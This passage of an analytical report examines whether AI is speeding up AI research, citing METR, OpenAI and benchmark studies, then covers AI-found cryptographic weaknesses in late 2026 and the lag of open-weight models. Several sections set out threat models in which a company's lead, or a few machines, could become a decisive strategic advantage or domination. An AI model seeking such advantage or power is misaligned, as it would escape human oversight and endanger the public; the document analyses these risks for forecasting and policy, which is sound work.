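Identical copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. This matters little when they divide up a job, as when each tests a different drug molecule. It matters a lot when they check each other's work. Suppose N copies estimate some quantity, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is r. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

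N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent estimates. If r is 0.2, ten copies are worth about 3.6 independent experts, and a million copies are worth 5. More copies barely help after that. Amodei suggests giving different groups of copies different extra training, which would reduce the correlation, but a blind spot from the original training might survive in all of them.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

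The copies could get around some of these limits by improving the software they run on. This is the feedback loop that Good described, and there is now evidence from inside two companies that an early version is operating.

The strongest evidence that progress has sped up comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic let it examine internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and interview about 15 members of staff. METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, compares how fast the company's models improved before and after October 2025, using an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after that date as before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

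METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to extracts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the assessors would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their very uncertain estimate that AI use accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. The AI mostly assisted human researchers rather than working alone.

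METR pointed out weaknesses in its own estimate. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much better the models are at other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. Staff told METR in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but the assessors treated this as very weak evidence.

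Outsiders cannot check the rest, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report and took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the removals leave readers relying on METR's judgement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's own team did not entirely agree.

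### Which research tasks AI can do

A doubling of the overall rate does not show which parts of the work AI has taken over. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, broke down the tasks that researchers had handed to coding agents, which are AI models that can write and run programs by themselves. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 23 per cent in March and 46 per cent by October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

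The rates vary widely by type of task. The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

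Suppose a project involves launching a training run, monitoring one and writing a piece of serving code. If success on each task is independent, the agents would finish the project unaided only about 7 per cent of the time. People would usually have to step in, so the lowest success rates affect the project's pace more than the highest.

OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to delegate to each new model rather than using a fixed set. The company warned that changes in their choices may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). But researchers may also hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, which would instead hide some of the progress.

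OpenAI also asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind two recent models. Those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited it with key insights. Those who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. In another survey, researchers said they would give up a median of 30 per cent of their team's computing, or alternatively 40 per cent of its staff, to keep the best coding agents for three months.

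### Whether AI can choose experiments

Deciding which experiment to run next is harder to delegate, because a bad choice wastes scarce computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from programming. The AI model being tested received a research problem, such as how best to select data for training a language model, and described experiments in words. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 chip and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Human experts worked under the same rules, with the same AI doing their coding.

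The researchers tested 24 experts and 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 on eight problems. At least two experts tried each problem, and the researchers compared the models with the best human attempt. If a model needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours, it has a "compute multiplier" of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

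These numbers are imprecise. The 95 per cent range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, partly because one model's results could differ enormously from problem to problem. The problems also suited AI models because each came with a fast, reliable way to score an answer, while researchers at a leading developer often have to invent their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The test also left out the task of choosing which problems are worth solving.

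None of the 540 solutions that the researchers classified contained an idea new to the scientific literature. The models adjusted or combined known methods. None of the human experts' solutions contained a new idea either, and forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent anything. People were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check.

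### Why faster progress makes a lead worth more

If AI speeds up AI research, a company a few months ahead of its rivals may have much more capable models. Bostrom made a version of this argument in *Superintelligence*, where the leader has no close rivals if AI advances from human level to superintelligence fast enough.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, applies the argument to today's companies. For the past couple of years, she writes, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other. When AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same gap in time becomes a much larger gap in ability. If two companies follow the same path and one is always the same number of months behind, the leader's advantage is a factor of 2^(lead / doubling time).

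| Lead | Doubling every year | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.12 times | 1.26 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times | 64 times |

A company with a three-month lead has 1.2 times the capability of its rival if capability doubles every year, and 8 times if it doubles every month. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic is much smaller than the difference between those two rates. If progress is twice as fast as it was two years ago, a three-month lead now gives the same advantage as a six-month lead did then. Companies in other industries have often had leads of that size without endangering anyone.

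The table also relies on a single number for capability, and nobody has a satisfactory one. On TasteVal, the rate of progress depends heavily on the measure chosen. The same models on the same problems double their compute multiplier every three months, but their final scores, which ignore how much computing they used, double only every 14.6 months and show no acceleration. A three-month lead therefore amounts to a factor of 2 on the first measure and about 1.15 on the second. In November OpenAI proposed measuring models by how well they predict text after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also by Mowshowitz, points out that this measure shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because most of the improvement came from later stages of training. The problem may be getting worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues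 (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

An index of model capability does not measure the other things a company needs to turn a better model into power, such as chips, factories, allies and soldiers. A model that scores eight times as high as a rival's might give its owner one decisive ability that the rival lacks, or it might do the same tasks with fewer errors.

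Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to use history to show how a lead in time becomes a lead in power. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron steamships, for example, made the best wooden fleets obsolete within about a decade. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, he reasoned, a lead of between four months and three years would give as large an advantage as 30 years did then. He put the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30 per cent or more.

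A project could get this far ahead even if it invented less than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all published discoveries as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore leads, and its lead grows if those secrets help it find more. Spies and talkative employees would narrow the gap, but he expected leaks to speed up much less than research, because humans would still be doing the spying and leaking. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery to itself, which he attributed to a whole economy being much leakier than one AI project.

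Kokotajlo later added a note saying that his original argument contained a big mistake. One problem is that a great power 30 years ahead also had 30 years' worth of better ships, guns and railways, and the factories to make more. An AI company would have better software but would run it on the same kinds of chips as its rivals. Keeping secrets is also expensive. Kokotajlo expected investors to support a leading project for about five years while it sold little, as Google had supported DeepMind, but such projects now need much more money. Epoch reports that Anthropic's sales rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which helps it pay for more computing. A company that stopped selling in order to protect its secrets might soon have fewer chips than a rival that kept selling. It could try to sell access to its model while hiding how the model works,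 as Google does with its search engine. The leading AI companies do roughly this.

### Experiments and the slowest step

The argument about leads assumes that AI research can keep speeding up. But AI researchers have to train trial models to find out which ideas work, and the same limited supply of chips has to run both these experiments and the copies that design them. If a company doubles its number of AI researchers without buying more chips, each has less than half as much computing power for experiments.

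Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research depends equally on researchers and on computing for experiments, and the company adds researchers but no experimental computing. Under the standard formula, research speeds up as follows.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
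|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace computing) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 (easier to replace computing) | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |

Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about which row is closest to the truth. In the top row, a million geniuses in a data centre would get only twice as much done as the present staff, because they would spend most of their time waiting for chips. In the bottom row, there is no limit to how much they could get done.

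The best reply is that good researchers waste fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn treat skill at choosing experiments as a multiplier on computing, so a model that needs half as many hours of chip time has in effect doubled its supply of chips. This raises the ceilings in the table because it increases the scarce input. They also found some evidence that thinking can partly replace experiments. When they made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results, it needed about a quarter less chip time to reach the same scores, though the total cost rose by 53 per cent and the reduction in chip time may have been due to chance.

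Jaffe and Sherburn then put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI research speeds up. The estimated probability that better judgement about experiments could sustain an explosion by itself rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from the middle of 2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that progress on small problems with quick answers carries over at the same rate to research on thousands of chips.

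METR also looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data, or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. METR said it was not confident in its view of the bottlenecks, which had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic removed the supporting analysis, so readers cannot judge whether the finding is sound.

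The tasks that AI does badly can also slow a project down, just as waiting for physical tests would slow Yudkowsky's emulated researchers. If AI did 80 per cent of a researcher's work instantly, the researcher would be five times as fast. To make the researcher ten times as fast, AI would have to take over half of the remaining work, which is usually the hardest part. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled this effect for programming. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of research needs coding and other work in fixed proportion, even instant coding can only double their output. Kwa's colleagues disagree with some of his assumptions, but a limit of this kind would explain why Anthropic's staff report working up to 12 times as fast while the company's models improve only about twice as fast.

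OpenAI expects a similar pattern. In September it warned that hard-to-automate tasks could slow progress as they take up more of its researchers' time, and that computing could matter more as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

The company's November report describes some of these harder tasks. According to TechRadar's summary, the agents still struggle with research judgement, planning experiments and software quality, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to fix. Infobae adds that some researchers complained of "AI slop", poor output that needs close review before wider use. Yet in an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024.

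Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between AI's performance on tests and in real work is growing. Popular forecasts extrapolate from the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured on tasks that a computer can mark. Naam compares these forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google and finds that agents handle much shorter tasks there. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. He used little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not published anything as detailed.

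Naam's evidence counts against the fastest forecasts, but it doesn't show that the feedback loop has stalled. The agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI still doubled in seven months. An agent can also be useful long before it can work unsupervised, if a person can judge its results faster than they could produce them. A company with millions of copies might then be limited by the few hundred people able to judge the work. One of the OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report thought people were still better at telling which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

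## Unreleased AI models, mathematics and cryptography

AI companies usually have stronger models than the ones they sell. In the autumn of 2026, a few people at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly using unreleased models, solved or advanced hundreds of mathematical problems and found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. By early December, governments had issued warnings, large companies had changed their plans and the price of bitcoin had fallen sharply. This is the closest current match to the claim that a few machines controlled by a few people could change the world.

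### Results that need no adoption

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven with very little human help. By the Xena Project's count, about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

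On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody had to read it before relying on it. Lean's community ran several independent checks and certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that one too.

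Once one person has published a proof of a theorem, anyone can rely on it, and unlike the first telephone, the theorem is useful even if nobody else uses it. Mathematicians had spent decades proving results that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof made all of those results unconditional at once, without anyone having to buy equipment, retrain staff or wait for a regulator.

The proof did little to change daily life, however. It also covers a more general hypothesis, so a fast test for prime numbers that the computer scientist Gary Miller published in 1976, which was certain to be right only if that hypothesis held, is now certain. But programs had long used a version with so small a chance of error that nobody worried about it, and since 2002 mathematicians have had another fast test that needs no unproved assumption. Even a theorem that reaches everyone in a day may change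 little unless it affects something people already depend on.

### Codes that depend on hard problems

Cryptography is the part of ordinary life most exposed to new mathematics. When someone logs in to a bank, their computer and the bank's rely on a calculation that is easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. As Gongora explains in *Digital security*, multiplying two very large prime numbers is much easier than working out which two primes somebody multiplied. RSA, a widely used system, depends on that difference, and another common system depends on a problem about elliptic curves. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, but people trust these systems because decades of attempts have failed to find a good enough shortcut.

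In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a powerful enough quantum computer would have such a shortcut. Cryptographers have since designed replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised three standards for them in 2024. Replacements were therefore already available when AI models began to find weaknesses.

An early example came in July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate for an additional post-quantum standard. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* (2026), the finding made the smallest version of HAWK about 67 million times easier to crack. Even so, a code that would have taken a trillion years to crack would still take about 15,000 years. More generally, Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When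 Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a mathematical breakthrough is not necessarily a cryptographic break.

HAWK's developers withdrew it the next day anyway, because the repairs would have made it too large or too slow to compete. They could act that quickly because HAWK was only a candidate. Withdrawing a code that banks, browsers and armies already use takes far longer.

### The autumn findings

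The table lists the main events that followed. Most of the dates from late November on come from the timeline in Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. The reports of paused research come from Reuters, as summarised in The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| "Recent months" | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately find weaknesses in cryptography and report them to the US government |
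| October and November | Anthropic and then Google reportedly put AI research on cryptography on hold |
| 25 November | The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he is virtually certain AI companies are holding back major results |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes four papers on lattice cryptography, and outside cryptographers see no practical danger in them |
| 2 December | The US National Security Agency (NSA) urges a faster move to post-quantum codes, and eight technology companies support it |
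| 3 December | Press reports carry British confirmation of a new and valid discovery |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm in a joint statement that they made the discoveries |

Many people confused the papers of 30 November with the findings behind the NSA's warning. The papers concern lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which supply the hard problems behind two of the NIST standards. Claude found a way for a quantum computer to attack some of these problems faster than before, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer who helped to assess the papers, said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall well short of what the attack needs. Anthropic nevertheless said it had become less confident in the long-term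 safety of the kind of lattice both standards rely on.

The companies have published much less about the other findings. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They add that the findings do not affect the NIST post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which the NSA had briefed, told the Financial Times that the discovery concerned other algorithms now in use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes the NCSC's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". This is the best public confirmation from outside the companies and the American government.

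The companies are withholding the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have not said whether both found the same weakness, how much easier it makes an attack, or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the weakness is like the HAWK finding, which is very significant in theory but perhaps harmless for years, or closer to a practical attack.

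Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. They could both be right, since Prince was telling people what to prepare for, and a finding can weaken an encryption method without coming close to breaking it.

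### How serious officials think it is

Official descriptions of the danger differ somewhat. The NSA called the discoveries, combined with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. On the same day, the NSA and two other American agencies jointly wrote that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). Anthropic and OpenAI say that there is no immediate threat to the public. Richard Horne, chief executive of the NCSC, told organisations with critical systems to act urgently but advised "a measured approach" for most users (NCSC, 2026).

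Some of the difference comes from the audience, since the NSA addressed its notice to people who run or supply military and intelligence systems, whose secrets may have to be kept for decades. The three agencies' wording also did not rule out an attack that was immediate but not widespread, such as one that only a rich government could afford, against a handful of targets. Nobody outside a small circle can check which reading is correct.

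### From a discovery to a falling market

No one has reported an attack that used the weaknesses. Every effect so far has come from people learning or suspecting that the weaknesses exist. The researchers told their companies, the companies told the American government, and the government warned the owners of sensitive systems. Arab News reports in *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* that Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting the warning. A day later, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic curve.

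Investors reacted too, although they could not examine what was being kept secret. Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves to prove that the owner of a coin has authorised a payment. On 4 December its price fell below $49,000 for the first time since February 2024, and two days later it was about $46,600, more than 20 per cent lower than a week before. With about 20 million bitcoins in existence, their owners had lost at least $230 billion on paper. The findings may not explain the whole fall, because rumours had circulated since November, many of them false. On the day bitcoin fell below $49,000, an OpenAI executive had to deny a hoax about a far larger mathematical breakthrough.

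According to The Block, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin complained that as long as the cryptocurrency network used elliptic curves, its security would depend on trusting AI companies and "whisper networks" not to hide attacks from its users. The companies knew something that the owners of a very large financial system needed to know and could not find out, even though the companies had not taken control of anything.

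The discovery has affected timetables less than the alarm suggests. So far it has mostly added urgency to a change that governments had already ordered because of quantum computing. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the replacement of their own codes from several years away to the first half of 2027, but most of the public deadlines were already in place. In March 2026 Google urged everyone to be ready by 2029 because of progress in quantum computing, according to Semafor's *Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns*. In June President Trump signed an order that brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. A rule that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant codes from 1 January 2027 also predates the notice, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. The NCSC kept its existing dates of 2031 for the most urgent work and 2035 for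 everything.

### Why the repair is slow

Changing a code means changing every device and program that uses it. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* describes the steps the NSA recommends. An organisation first has to find where it uses cryptography, including in websites, private networks, wi-fi, staff logins and the signatures that show software is genuine. It then has to set up new authorities to issue digital certificates, reissue the certificates, sign its software again, install its suppliers' updates and make sure nobody leaves the old settings on. It also has to isolate and monitor any equipment it cannot change.

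Some systems can move to post-quantum cryptography quickly. Many web servers need only new settings to use the current version of the protocol that secures web connections, and that version supports post-quantum cryptography. Other equipment checks its software using a method built into the hardware. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* notes that this method may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so the owner may have to replace the machine. The NSA has estimated that a new form of cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

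People also put the work off. Gongora, whose colleague at De Montfort University has developed a new encryption system, writes that organisations consistently accept that they must act and then ask whether they could wait a few more years.

Delaying the switch to new codes is risky even if no attack is yet possible, because spies already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and new codes can't protect messages that have already been copied. The mathematician Michele Mosca's rule adds the number of years the information must stay secret to the number of years the replacement will take. If an attack becomes possible before that much time has passed, some of the secrets will come out too early. For example, a hospital that must protect its records for 20 years and needs five years to change its systems is safe only if no attack becomes possible within 25 years.

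One attacker who knows how to break a code can act alone, but millions of organisations have to adopt the defence. A few machines could therefore do harm through cryptography much faster than they could help to prevent it. The attacker would still need intercepted messages, enough computing power and people able to act on what they read, just as wartime codebreakers needed armies. Large intelligence services have all of these, but most criminals and AI companies lack the intercepted messages.

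### Whether one owner could have kept the secret

Two companies separately made such a discovery within months of each other, and neither expects to be the last. "American labs are not the only research labs," they wrote. If only one company had been able to make the discovery, it could have kept the knowledge for as long as it liked. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The three American agencies expect such abilities to spread widely, including to criminals and hostile states, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

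Two discoveries at leading American companies are only modest evidence about other developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar methods, large supplies of chips and staff who have worked for both. A developer with weaker models might take much longer. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* found that most assessments put China slightly less than a year away from having models with comparable hacking abilities, if it does not have them already. This is a rough guide, because finding mistakes in software is a different skill from finding shortcuts in mathematics, but it suggests a lead of about a year at most, compared with the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

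The owner of a mathematical secret also cannot know whether anyone else has it. American instruments could detect a Soviet bomb test, but a foreign agency that found the same weakness could use it for years without any visible sign. The joint statement named no algorithm, but it may have helped rivals by announcing that there was something to find, as Hiroshima helped Soviet physicists.

Anthropic could not keep even the title of its harmless lattice research secret. It had privately shown the findings to several cryptographers in November. On 29 November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted one paper's title in scrambled form, and by the next morning someone had unscrambled it.

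If a government had made the discovery first, kept it secret and found that it allowed a practical attack, it could have read other countries' messages until they changed their codes. This would have been a great advantage in diplomacy and war, but it would not have met Pimpale's test for a decisive strategic advantage, because reading a rival's messages does not by itself stop the rival from building stronger technology. The advantage would also have shrunk as other countries adopted post-quantum codes, which many were already doing.

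### The argument over slowing the research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. Three days later, Reuters reported that Google had paused too. Reports differ on how complete the pause is. An AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took the joint statement to mean that the two companies were still running tests. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* may explain the difference. It reports that the agency wanted only small, tightly defined teams to continue, in close coordination with it, so most of the work could have stopped while some went on.

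According to Reuters, the NSA is also considering stricter rules. AI industry workers who do sensitive work on cryptography might need security clearances, companies might have to limit how well commercial models can find weaknesses, and the agency might see any important finding first. Nobody has said whether these rules will become binding. Seeing findings first would give one government agency the kind of early knowledge that the two companies have now. The NSA protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it would sometimes have a reason to keep a weakness secret.

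Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argues against slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, holds that testing codes hard makes them stronger, and that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If responsible researchers stop looking, hostile ones can still find the same weaknesses, and defenders get no warning. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports that she does not think the recent findings show that current encryption is failing. She wants careful disclosure and systems whose codes are easy to replace. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption technology, but cryptographers commonly hold that a code earns trust by surviving attacks.

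Her argument is hard to answer as far as rivals' own research goes, because an American pause does not slow that research in other countries. A pause could still help against theft. Thieves could steal any new attack that a company discovers, and AI companies have suffered intrusions. If their rivals are a year behind, finding fewer attacks during that year leaves less to steal while defenders replace their codes. But a company can get much of this benefit without giving up the search by letting few people see the findings, as Anthropic and OpenAI say they do. A pause also helps little if organisations wait instead of using the time to replace their codes.

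### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic had faced a similar problem in the spring, when Claude Mythos Preview proved very good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. The company restricted the model's release and in April launched Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations would find and repair such flaws before attackers could use them. ITWeb reports that the founding partners included Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division, Apple and Cisco, and that the project later grew to about 200 organisations, including NATO. Within weeks the project had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

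A software flaw is usually in one program, whose maker can send users a fix. A weakness in a mathematical problem affects every product that relies on the problem, and no small correction will remove it. Each software flaw is therefore easier to deal with, but there are a great many of them. People have to confirm that each reported flaw is real, and Anthropic has acknowledged that human researchers could become a bottleneck.

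The restriction could only delay the spread of these hacking abilities. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said they expected the hacking abilities of the strongest models to become broadly available within the year, whatever the companies did to withhold them. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, in a statement quoted in CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from an industry body funded by the leading developers, describes the abilities of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the continuation of a long trend rather than an unexpected jump. If that is right, other developers following the same trend will soon reach the same point. About 200 organisations had a head start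 of some months, and everyone else's safety depended on how quickly those organisations released fixes and how many people installed them.

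## How released AI models spread to rivals and users

The Five Eyes agencies expected others to catch up with the best hacking models within months. AI models released since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 can help check such forecasts, because outsiders have tested most of the important ones and know when each level of ability first went on sale.

Most of the measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and customers send it requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, while the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

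### How many months behind

The usual way to measure a follower's lag is to count the days since a leading model first matched its score on a set of tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so release-day figures make followers look closer than they usually are.

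Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, which gives four months. It counts an open model as having caught up once the older leading model no longer scores higher by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher than the leader, the average rises to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so four months seems to understate the lag.

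CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models like students who have sat the same exam. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

In April 2026 CAISI used this method to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It appeared only two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen for its own report. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that were not public. Both DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent on one published mathematics contest, but on an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

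The table adds hacking results from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, and two specialised tests listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The last row compares countries and includes closed Chinese models.

| Measured by | What they compared | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model, general index | December 2026 | 3 months |
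| Raschka | Best American open model, general index | December 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open model, general index | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | Two leading open models, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open model, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open models, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | 7 months |
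| Epoch AI | Chinese models, general index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

It is unclear whether the lag is growing. AISI put the lag in hacking at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models had narrowed the gap by July. On Epoch AI's general index, the average lag rose slightly, from three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026.

### Why the real gap may differ

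Developers can tune a model to tests that everyone can see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, estimates that open models are four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. Estimates of the gap based mostly on public tests may therefore be several months too low.

The measurements also start from the day a closed model goes on sale, when its developer may already have had it for months. OpenAI's mathematical results in October came from a model that nobody outside the company could test. If a leader finishes a model three months before releasing it and a follower releases its own after one month, the true lag is two months longer than the measured one. This hidden lag matters a great deal for the claim about a few machines, because an owner seeking domination would have no reason to release its best system.

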